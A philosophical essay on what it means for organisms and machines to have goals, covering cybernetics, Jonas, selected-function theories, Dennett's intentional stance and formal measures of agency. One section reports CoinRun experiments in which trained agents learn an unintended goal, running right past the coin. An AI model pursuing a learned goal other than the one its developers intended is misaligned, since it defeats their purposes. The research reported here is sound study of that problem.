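> The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to appear, the cat would catch it, adjusting its movements as necessary.

No actual mouse has to appear for this to be true. Sommerhoff's definition already had this form, and Nagel sometimes wrote about the kidneys in the same way. Tugby shows why the repair is hard to make work by comparing it with attempts to define properties such as fragility in terms of what would happen if someone struck the object.

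Suppose that the cat's owner would put down some salmon just as a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse, so the conditional is false, although the cat was waiting for a mouse. Adding "provided that its goal does not change" makes the definition circular. David Lewis proposed a better proviso for fragility and similar properties: the thing's relevant internal properties must stay the same for long enough. The same proviso solves the problem with the cat, because the salmon would change the cat's internal state.

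The definition doesn't account for outside interference. A bird of prey may try to kill its victims but only ever wound them because odd shadows confuse it. The kill never follows, even though nothing inside the bird changes. The definition also attributes goals that do not exist. Scheffler's cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the definition implies that its crouching is directed at cream. Excluding all obstacles and distractions would require an endless list. If an obstacle is instead defined as whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

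Another question is what makes such conditionals true. If the cat would chase a mouse because catching one is its goal, the conditional depends on the goal and cannot define it. Tugby compares this to the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro*, which asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

So the repair fails as a definition, but it is still good evidence. Tugby's dilemma is also less serious for simple machines than for cats. A torpedo would turn if the ship turned because of how its microphones are connected to its rudder, and an engineer can describe this connection without mentioning a goal.

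Scheffler's difficulty remains for the torpedo even if we know every such conditional. The torpedo would turn towards a ship, and also towards a decoy that made the same noise. Its goal may be to hit ships, in which case hitting the decoy is a failure, or to reach the source of the noise, in which case hitting the decoy is a success. Both descriptions predict the same movements in every trial, so no further experiment on the torpedo's steering could decide between them.

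Tugby accounts for missed goals by treating goal-directedness as a real, irreducible power of a system. Salt has the power to dissolve even if it never gets wet, and a system can likewise have a power directed at an outcome that never happens. This account requires accepting that directedness is a basic feature of nature, and Tugby admits that it may not cover impossible goals. It also doesn't explain how anyone could find out whether a torpedo's power is directed at ships or at noise.

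### Implicit and explicit goals

Fred Adams and others instead proposed that the system contains a representation of its goal. This proposal deals with missing goals in the same way as Powers's reference signal. For a thermostat, the representation would be the position of the dial. Tugby reports the objection that a thermostat is far too simple to literally represent anything, except in the sense that people can read its dial.

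We can avoid arguing over the thermostat by separating implicit goals from explicit ones. A system has an implicit goal if its causal organisation makes it plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome. It has an explicit goal if one of its states represents the outcome. *goal directedness*, an article on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, applies the idea to artificial agents. An agent with no internal representation of a goal may still learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes its surroundings converge on a certain state.

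The trained program that steers a figure through a maze could be either kind. It might contain a state that represents the exit and use that state to work out a route, or it might only have learned which way to turn at each junction. Both kinds of program would behave alike from familiar starting points.

The distinction better explains the case of the bird that wounds its prey, since killing is its explicit goal even though its behaviour reliably converges on wounding. It also explains why a missing pin is such a problem for definitions based on behaviour. A hunt for a pin that doesn't exist converges on nothing, so any goal it has must be explicit. The first section's argument for machine intentions started from the premise that an intention represents an outcome. Feedback can give a machine an implicit goal without giving it such a representation.

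### The possibility of mistakes

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that goal-directed activity can go wrong by beginning too early, stopping too late or pursuing the wrong thing. The marble cannot go wrong in any of these ways. *Biological Mistakes* (Oderberg, Hill and colleagues) likewise distinguishes organisms, which get things wrong, from atoms and inorganic molecules, which only follow physical law.

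Hill and colleagues explain mistakes by what they call markers. An organism responds to a sign of the thing that matters to it rather than directly to the thing itself. Clotting serves to prevent dangerous blood loss, but platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, can't detect an injury as such. They react to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. This sequence stays the same across very different injuries. Similarly, a mammal stops eating partly because its stomach is stretched. If it waited for the nutrients to reach its tissues, which commonly takes several hours, it would overeat badly.

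A marker is distinct from what it marks, so one can occur without the other. The amino-acid sequence that marks injury also occurs on fatty deposits in the arteries, where there is no injury, and the clot that forms can block the artery. The worm *C. elegans* finds food by smell, but some harmful bacteria smell like food. Worms that have been misled by the smell can learn to avoid it. Hill and colleagues cite this learning as evidence against field theory, because the bacteria around the worm are the same before and after it learns, and only its response has changed.

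Markers also remove the need for a signal from the goal. Even when the goal exists, the signal comes from something associated with it, so a missing goal is only an extreme case of the normal situation. Sometimes there is no useful signal while the system is working. A bird building a nest cannot yet know whether chicks will survive in it, so Hill and colleagues argue that it must build to an internal standard. Young zebra finches practise their fathers' song thousands of times, and brain recordings show more dopamine activity when an attempt comes closer to that song.

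This proposal handles both the marble and the missing mouse better than the others do, but it needs to get a standard of correctness from somewhere. Clotting has the same chemistry in a wound as on a fatty deposit, and the clot on the deposit is a mistake only because clotting is supposed to stop bleeding. Hill and colleagues take the standard from what organisms need to survive, but a torpedo has no such needs. Their definition of a marker also itself refers to a goal.

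Feedback doesn't determine what counts as a mistake either. If a device has a feedback loop with a sensor, a setting and its own source of power, an experimenter can discover which quantity it controls, and at what value, by disturbing it. The thermostat and the torpedo have such a loop, but the marble doesn't. However, the torpedo controls its heading relative to a noise, and it does that equally well whether the noise comes from a ship or a decoy. If hitting the decoy is a mistake, something besides the feedback loop has to make it one, such as the purposes of the torpedo's builders.

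## Whether an artificial system's goal is its own

The torpedo's builders wanted to sink ships, and theirs may be the only purpose involved. As Nahas explains, Aristotle and Kant both held that a knife gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, while a living thing is directed at its own growth, survival and reproduction through its own activity. A machine that steers itself does not fit neatly into either category, and a machine that learns fits even less well.

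Philosophers have given three main accounts of what makes a goal belong to a system. Some say a machine's goal is always its designers' goal. Others say a goal belongs to a system because of the selection or training that shaped the system, and a third group says it is because of the work the system does to keep itself in existence.

### The designers' purposes

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued for the first answer in a critique of cybernetics that he published in 1953. His argument has four steps.

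1. A state in which a process ends is not, just for that reason, its goal.
2. A thing has a goal only if it has something at stake in reaching it, such as a need or a concern.
3. A feedback machine has nothing at stake.
4. So any goal we find in a feedback machine belongs to the people who built it or use it.

Jonas first criticised the 1943 definition of a goal as a final condition. Like Taylor, he thought it too broad, since it makes any end state a goal. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) make a similar objection to theories that equate goals with attractors. On those theories, the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

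Jonas illustrated the point with the essay's comparison between purpose tremor and a badly adjusted machine. According to Jonas, the patient fails by his own standard because he is trying to drink, while the machine that overshoots misses only our goal. Nahas adds that we think of the man as a patient because he fails by his own standard.

This is a fair criticism of the 1943 wording, but it is weaker against later accounts of feedback. When a steering machine overshoots, the gap between its heading and its setting exists whether or not anyone wants the machine to settle. Jonas could answer that the gap is not a failure *for the machine*, but that answer depends on the second step of his argument.

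Jonas also imagined a torpedo steered by a human pilot. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is only an instrument. Engineers then replace the pilot with a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder. Jonas held that the purpose does not pass to the regulator, which is just another mechanical part, and that it makes no sense for the whole torpedo to suddenly acquire one. He is probably right about the regulator. But no single neuron in the pilot's brain has a purpose either, so we can infer little about the whole from a part's lack of purpose. Jonas's only remaining argument about the whole torpedo is that it has nothing at stake.

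Jonas thought that living things differ from machines in having needs. An organism must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to stay alive, whereas a machine still exists when it is switched off. He thought that need also involves "inwardness", a point of view that we recognise in other creatures because we have living bodies ourselves. Nahas quotes his remark that "life can be known only by life". Jonas thought a disembodied observer could not see what metabolism is for.

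The second step assumes what Jonas needs to prove. He gives good reasons to think that living things have needs and pursue goals because of them, but he does not show that only things with needs can have goals, which is the claim his opponents deny. Saying that the unsteady machine misses *our* goal already assumes that it has none of its own. (Bedau's view that a goal requires some value has a similar weakness.) The torpedo that steers towards hospital ships because of a wiring fault is also a problem for the fourth step, since its course serves neither its builders' goal nor its users'. Jonas could say that the torpedo has no goal, but he would need a reason other than its lack of needs.

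His third step may be true only of the machines of his time. Engineers could in principle build a machine that has needs, if having needs means depending on one's own activity to keep existing. If having needs means having an inner point of view, the argument is about experience.

Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and contemporary of Jonas, gave a historical argument for a similar conclusion. Nahas explains that, for Canguilhem, early machines such as pulleys were obviously extensions of the human body, because they worked only while someone operated them. Once machines had their own store of energy, people could forget this. Canguilhem thought that self-regulating machines changed nothing fundamental, since they were only machines on top of other machines. Deborah Johnson has since similarly tied the behaviour of computers to their designers' intentions. Canguilhem also thought that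 a machine's purpose is more rigid than an organism's, because a machine built for one job cannot take on another, while organisms improvise. This claim about rigidity is less true of a system whose engineers decided only how to train it than of a torpedo, whose engineers decided what its rudder would do in response to each sound.

### Functions that come from selection and learning

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but we have them because they pump, so pumping is their function. Christopher Boorse replied with the counterexample of a leak in a gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair the hose, but poisoning people is not the leak's function.

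Many philosophers of biology, including Ruth Millikan, tie functions to natural selection. Hearts that pumped well helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's selected function. This gives a standard of correctness without a designer, because a heart that cannot pump fails to do what hearts were selected for.

Fred Dretske applied a similar idea to what a single animal learns. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Seeing a red pellet puts the bird's visual system into a certain state. When the bird pecks and the pellet tastes good, a connection forms between that state and pecking. On Dretske's theory, the pecking is now an action because the state is correlated with red pellets and the bird learned to peck in that state partly because of this correlation. A thermostat does not act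 in this sense, because the connection between its metal strip and the heating was made by its manufacturer, not learned.

Butlin thinks Dretske's three conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it gave a probability for each category for each picture, and the software compared this output with the correct label and adjusted the network. Eventually some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlated with pictures of pandas and caused it to answer "panda". AlexNet meets all three conditions, but it isn't pursuing a goal; it only has a function, as a heart does.

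AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the right answer to each input and the system's answer has no effect on what it sees next. In reinforcement learning, which trained the maze program described earlier, the feedback is only a reward and a new situation, and the new situation depends partly on what the system just did. A move that brings no immediate reward may be the only way to reach a large one later.

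One common method, Q-learning, deals with this by keeping an estimate Q of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that move in the direction of an error:

error = R + γ × (best estimate in the new situation) − (estimate for the move just made)

R is the reward just received, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose turning right at a junction leads to a dead end worth 1 point, while turning left leads to a corridor with an exit worth 10 at its far end. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. On the program's first trip to the left, the error for turning left is 0, so that estimate stays at 0. The error for walking down the corridor is 10, so that estimate rises to 5. On the next trip, the error for turning left is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5,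 and its estimate rises to 2.25, although the turn itself has never earned a point. After many trips, the estimate for turning left approaches 9 and the estimate for turning right approaches 1.

Butlin concludes that such a program turns left *because* this leads to a reward later. In his view an agent is a system that has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that is sensitive to this kind of usefulness, and only agents have goals. He applies this strictly:

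- A program that finds the best route from a map its programmers supplied is not an agent, because it has learned nothing.
- A program that has learned from rewards is still an agent after engineers switch the learning off, because its past learning explains what it does.
- A program that learned by supervised learning to copy that agent's every move is not an agent, because its own training was never sensitive to where the moves led.

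Butlin argued in 2022 that a language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs during that training do not change its later inputs. This conclusion does not extend to a language-model agent that developers also train by reward on whole tasks, because each command it issues during that training affects what it reads next.

The rule about copies is the least convincing of the three. Two programs could make the same moves in every maze, and Butlin would say that only one has a goal. His reason is that a theory of action should explain why a system produces its outputs, and the two programs produce theirs for different reasons. But his distinction doesn't help predict what either program would do in a new maze.

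### The coin at the end of the level

If training gives a system a goal, we should be able to tell from its history what the goal is. This is hard to do in CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, states that the goal of every level is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". A figure starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, and the coin is the only source of reward. As long as the coin is always at the end of the level, it makes no difference whether the agent is after the coin or the place.

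In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to collect a coin that always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end of a level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to new situations but the intended goal does not.

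Later studies found the same thing. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The coin often lies in the agent's path, and the paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

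Even "the end of the level" may not be quite the goal these agents had learned. Langosco and colleagues trained them using an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers changed the game so that the figure could pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor carried on through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had therefore learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

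Theories of selected function can describe the actor in two ways. One starts from what earned the reward. The software gave points for touching the coin, so the agent's behaviour was selected for getting the coin, and running past it is a mistake. This would make the right-hand side of the level a marker for the coin, much as an amino-acid sequence is a marker for an injury. The other, Dretske's, starts from what the agent learned to respond to. If it learned to respond to openings on its right and not to the coin, then its goal is moving right, and running past the coin is not a mistake. Butlin's account suggests a third candidate for the goal, reward itself, because it explains an agent's actions by their contribution to greater reward.

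Another of the group's experiments is harder to explain by history alone. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Every rewarded object had been both yellow and a line, so the agent's past rewards do not favour colour over shape. The preference must have come from the way this kind of network learns, and it is now a property of the trained agent.

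More varied training can remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin if it was in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them wherever they were. In both cases, training included situations where an agent could reach the end without getting the coin, and only getting the coin was rewarded.

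The original agent was selected for getting coins, but it is guided by a tendency to move right. This tendency predicts what the agent does when the coin is moved, so it better describes the agent's goal, if it has one. These experiments don't show that the agent represents an outcome, so the goal may be only implicit. Nobody intended this goal or rewarded it as such, so it is hard to see how it could belong to the agent's designers, who wanted it to get the coin.

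### A duplicate with no history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, behaves as Davidson would. If Swampman reaches for a glass of water and someone nudges his arm, he corrects his aim, and if the glass is empty, he looks for a tap. But natural selection did not shape him and he has never learned anything, so on a historical theory he has no goals.

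Butlin accepts this conclusion. He says that Swampman would not *immediately* be an agent, so he could become one as he starts to learn. Millikan defends her theory by saying that it is about what functions actually are, not every case we can imagine. Real hearts and habits all have histories that explain why they exist and what counts as their going wrong. On this view, an extremely unlikely coincidence like Swampman doesn't test the theory, just as an imaginary liquid that looks like water doesn't test chemistry.

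This is a good defence of history as the source of *functions*, but a weaker one for goals, because we also use goals to explain what a system will do next. Swampman and Davidson both look for a tap because of how their brains are arranged now.

A trained network is stored as a long list of numbers. When developers copy the list to another computer, the copy can inherit the original's history under a historical theory of goals. But suppose a random-number generator happened to produce the same list. The resulting program would run to the right in CoinRun and go past the coin, just as the trained network does. Under a historical theory, it would have no goal, although observers would have the same reasons to ascribe one to it. History seems to explain how a system acquired its goal, and perhaps what it was supposed to do, but having the goal depends on how the system works now.

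### Keeping oneself in existence

The third answer is also based on the system as it is now. Barandiaran and Rama belong to a tradition, partly inspired by Jonas, that starts from the fact that organisms maintain themselves. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on this pumping and the heart depends on the rest of the body. This function doesn't depend on a history of selection, so Swampman's heart has it from the moment he appears.

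Barandiaran and Rama extend this from the body to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but an animal has a whole network of interdependent habits that make up its behavioural identity. The animal's most general goal is to maintain this identity, and its other goals are ways of doing so. Someone looking for ginger ale at a party may be thirsty, but may also want the drink for its associations and for the company. If there is none in the fridge, he tries the shop and then a café, because each goal serves a wider one.

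They pay particular attention to what happens when behaviour ends. They point out that a robot may halt after finishing its task only because its instructions require it to, in which case success or failure makes no difference to it. A real failure leads a creature to try again, change its method, or give up and turn to something else.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an error that infants of about 8 to 12 months make. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. The CoinRun agent similarly goes to the place that used to be right. But infants look at the people around them more after searching in the wrong place, and psychologists have told Barandiaran and Rama that some then go straight to B. Reports of the CoinRun agent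 describe no change when it passes the coin. This difference is a reason to think that the infant wants the toy and that the agent is not after the coin, and it doesn't depend on the claim that every goal comes from self-maintenance.

Self-sacrifice is a problem for that stronger claim. A worker bee that stings a mammal usually dies, and a parent may run into a burning house to save a child. Barandiaran and Rama could say that the parent is maintaining an identity as a parent rather than a body, but that identity also ends if the parent dies. A better reply is that self-maintenance explains where goals come from, not what they are. The parent's concern for the child developed within a network of habits that normally sustains itself, but it can still lead to an act that destroys the network. This reply works, but it implies that a system can fully have a goal whose pursuit will end it. It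 also makes self-maintenance a fact about the goal's origin, which brings back some of the problems with appealing to history. For the bee, natural selection gives a simpler explanation, since a sting that kills one worker may save thousands of her relatives.

Nahas prefers to say that an organism pursues a way of life, made up of many activities that fit together over its life cycle. This account fits a Pacific salmon, which dies after spawning, better than the idea that an organism is always trying to preserve itself. It is less helpful for machines, because it is unclear what would count as a machine's way of life.

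A machine built to maintain itself is the opposite test case for the theory. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger doesn't qualify, because it stays intact if its battery runs flat. A mining robot would qualify if it made its own fuel, replaced its worn parts with parts it had made, lost any skill it didn't use, and fell apart if it stopped working. Barandiaran and Rama deny that artefacts with externally assigned goals are truly purposeful, but this robot would have the precarious existence, sustained by its own activity, that they say ordinary machines lack. Excluding it because it is made of metal would be arbitrary.

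Suppose a second robot runs the same control program, but technicians refuel and repair it. Both robots dig towards a seam of ore and go round a rockfall to reach it. The theory implies that only the first could be pursuing the ore as a goal of its own. Yet the same thing makes both robots turn at the rockfall. The first robot has something to lose if it fails, and the second may not, but this seems to affect how much the goal matters to each robot, not whether each has it.

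### Objectives set in advance

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine goal-direction because they work within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". They contrast these systems with a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive. The bacterium does this without being conscious, and they accept that a future machine might too.

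The bacterium did not choose its goal, however. Natural selection gave it the mechanisms that steer it towards food, just as training gave the CoinRun agent its tendency to run right. Dennett argues that human purposes are derived in this way as well. If a system's own goals must originate in the system itself, then neither the bacterium nor the artificial agent has a goal of its own.

Calling a trained system's objective pre-programmed is also misleading. In CoinRun, the programmers rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, but the trained agent went somewhere else. Anyone who inferred its objective from the code would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

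Formosa and colleagues also object that language models rely on fixed training data and cannot change their behaviour in response to new experience. This fairly describes the stored network between rounds of training, but not a language-model agent in the middle of a task, which reads an error message and tries a different command. The agent may lose what it has learned when the task ends, unless it saves it to a memory file, but a goal can guide the agent's behaviour during a task without lasting beyond it.

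Their argument is stronger on autonomy, which they distinguish from basic agency. An autonomous agent can form its own goals, reflect on its values and revise them. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others have imposed values on these systems, which cannot critically examine them. The systems may be unable to do this, but a person who grew up under such oppression still has goals and acts on them, even if we doubt that the goals are authentically hers. The comparison therefore counts against the earlier claim that a system with a preset objective has no genuine goal at all.

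## Ascribing goals and intentions because the ascription predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent that has them. On his view there is no further fact to discover, and whether the system has a goal doesn't depend on its history or needs. Swampman therefore passes this test as easily as Davidson does. The CoinRun agent, by the same test, wants to move right rather than to get the coin, because that is the desire that predicts what it does when someone moves the coin.

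### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we work out what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time on its dial without knowing what is inside. The intentional stance has its own procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
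2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it can perceive.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best gets it what it wants if its beliefs are true.

One of his early examples was a chess computer. A human opponent cannot trace the computer's millions of operations, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it knows the position and wants to win.

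In another example, an onlooker hears a woman's side of a telephone call and gathers that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The onlooker predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would make the same prediction with far more work. Dennett thought they would also have missed something, because the prediction would have been just as good if the husband had taken another road or gone to a different shop.

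Many readers took this to mean that beliefs are useful fictions. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett replied that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, even if that description gets some details wrong. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off by a simple rule about their neighbours. A five-cell shape called the glider travels diagonally across the grid. The rule refers only to cells, but anyone who notices gliders can predict the grid far faster than by applying the rule cell by cell. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in behaviour. We can choose whether to look for them, but our choice doesn't affect whether the predictions come true. He also accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that no deeper fact would make one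 of them right.

### The beliefs of a thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) distinguished whether an ascription is legitimate from whether it is useful, which Dennett's test treats as one question. He proposed that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. An ascription can therefore be legitimate but almost useless, as in his example of a thermostat. He conceded that engineers can understand a thermostat well without mentioning beliefs, and that he chose the example partly to provoke people who found such talk sloppy.

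McCarthy's thermostat leaves the heating as it is while the room is within a degree of the setting. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heating is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. It does not have to understand the concept of cold, because the ascription is in our language, not the thermostat's. If someone cut its wires to the furnace, McCarthy would still say that it knew the room was too cold, because thinking so helps a repairer.

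The ascriptions become more useful as systems become more complicated. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had failed to shut off the hot water because a valve was stuck, and no part of the system could detect the failure.

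McCarthy gave several reasons why ascribing beliefs to a program remains useful even when we have its complete code. We usually cannot observe the program's current state, a simulation of the program and its surroundings may run a billion times too slowly, and an ascription may support generalisations that no finite number of simulations could. He too used the Game of Life, imagining robots built out of its cells that know the rule and the starting state of their world. Simulating that world takes longer than the events themselves, so a robot's simulation can never catch up with the present. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots.

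As McCarthy acknowledged, these reasons all come from limits on what an observer can find out or calculate. They support the usefulness of ascribing beliefs, but legitimacy depends on his other condition, and it is doubtful that a thermostat fully meets it. Someone who believes that a room is too cold may put on a jumper, complain, or decide that the milk will keep, depending on what else she believes and wants, whereas the thermostat's "belief" can lead to only one response. McCarthy could say that the thermostat simply has fewer beliefs than a person does, but we learn much less about a system from a belief that cannot combine with others.

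### The charge that everything qualifies

We can also treat a stone as an agent that wants to stay where it is and believes that keeping still will achieve this, and doing so predicts its behaviour very well. The objection also has a mathematical form. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. For any system, we can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else, so the system counts as maximising it.

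Dennett answered that treating the stone as an agent gives us no predictions that we didn't already have. Anyone who knows that the stone is heavy and that nobody is pushing it expects it to stay put. McCarthy preferred the ascription with the fewest beliefs that still accounts for what a system does, and a stone that does nothing needs none. These replies work for the stone, but the thermostat is less clear, because we can predict everything from knowing that the strip bends and closes a switch that we could predict from the thermostat's supposed beliefs.

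*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) sets a higher standard for agency than Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". List thinks this definition makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats successful explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. Physicists likewise believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't conclude that gravity consists in being a good explanation. The evidence for agency is strongest when we cannot adequately explain a system in any other way.

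By this standard, people are agents but thermostats and chess computers are not, because we can explain the machines' behaviour equally well without mentioning choice. List thinks there are good reasons to regard many current AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, because describing only their algorithms would leave out much of what they can do.

List's account of free will also requires causal control, which an agent has over an action if its intention makes the difference to whether the action happens. For example, List raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. He would not have raised it without that intention, and he would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. An AI system would meet this condition if its actions varied systematically with its goal states, which an experimenter could check by changing those states.

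List is right to separate agency from the evidence for it, but his verdict on the chess computer is doubtful. He says that we could replace the talk of choosing with a function that takes each position on the board to the next. A comparable function for a thermostat fits on one line, but nobody can write one out for a strong chess program without referring to the program's own scoring of positions. List concedes in a note that this may not really get rid of choice. The chess computer thus seems closer to the AI systems he accepts than to the thermostat. Whether an explanation is indispensable may also depend on who is using it, since Dennett's Martians could predict behaviour without ascribing beliefs. And the failure of physical prediction is weak evidence of agency by itself. Nobody can calculate a hurricane molecule by molecule, but we don't infer that it has goals, so the intentional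 explanation must also succeed in explaining the behaviour.

### Agents that would have acted differently

If a rock is exactly the right size to block a pipe, we could hypothesise that it is trying to stop the water, and it would achieve that goal perfectly. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this case against any definition of agents that considers only what a system actually does. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would have adopted a different way of acting if their actions had affected the world differently. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would not have changed if the pipe had been wider.

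Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse chooses a direction, but there is ice on the floor, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are

if it chooses right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

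if it chooses left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The experimenter now changes the ice so that the mouse slips to the opposite side three times out of four. Choosing left is now the more reliable way to reach the cheese on the right. A mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left once it has had enough trials to learn about the new ice. If it keeps choosing right, its earlier success doesn't show that it was choosing in order to get the cheese.

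The method can also distinguish ends from means. The experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adjusts its behaviour, it had wanted to reach the right-hand square only for the cheese.

This is a stricter requirement than plasticity and persistence. A torpedo adjusts when a ship turns, but if someone reversed the connection to its rudder, it would steer away from every ship it detected. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat attached to a device that cools the room instead of heating it. The thermostat would go on sending the same signals, so they don't count it as an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so they do count the thermostat together with its design process. Similarly, a network that has stopped learning will usually not adapt, but training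 in the altered surroundings would have produced a different network, so they consider the whole training process to be the agent.

Butlin reached the opposite verdict on a network whose learning has stopped. His view has some merit, because an agent that has a goal can still fail the test if it doesn't learn how its actions work. A woman who puts on glasses that swap left and right will at first reach the wrong way for her cup, though she still wants it. Kenton and colleagues allow for this by requiring that the agent be aware of the change. But a frozen network may fail only because it cannot find out about the change, which doesn't show that it has no goal. If a language-model agent, however, read in a file that two commands had exchanged their effects, and then issued the other command, it would have adapted without retraining.

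### Scoring a mouse

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a score based on an idea taken directly from Dennett. A system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its choices better than chance by assuming it is pursuing a goal.

In their simplest example there is no ice. Cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is and goes one way or the other. The hypothesis is that the mouse values getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the mouse could have, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. With two paths this gives

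probability of taking the cheese path = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it might as well toss a coin, and as β grows it almost never misses. The score uses whichever β predicts the mouse best:

score = average of log₂(probability given to the path the mouse took) − log₂(½)

If the mouse takes the cheese path with probability q, the best prediction is q itself, and the score comes to

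1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A mouse with q = 0.8 scores 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn 0.28 into 0.19 and 1 into 0.69.) The same definition gives these results for some other mice:

| What the mouse does | Probability of taking the cheese path | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.5 | 0 |
| Usually goes to the cheese | 0.8 | 0.28 bits |
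| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 bit |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always turns left | 0.5 | 0 |

The score quantifies Dennett's idea of a real pattern. Someone who knows where the cheese is each time, but has no hypothesis about the mouse, needs one bit to record each move. With the hypothesis, a good code for the 0.8 mouse's moves needs only 0.72 bits per move on average.

The mouse that avoids cheese gets the maximum score because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scores for doing worse than chance can be given a minus sign if preferred. The mouse that always turns left is completely predictable, but it scores 0 for cheese and would score a full bit if the proposed goal were to be on the left. A score therefore depends on both the system and the proposed goal. If the proposed goal may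 be the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum, which is the same problem as the stone's perfect utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over outcomes, not actions. For the same reason, they say, scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us very little.

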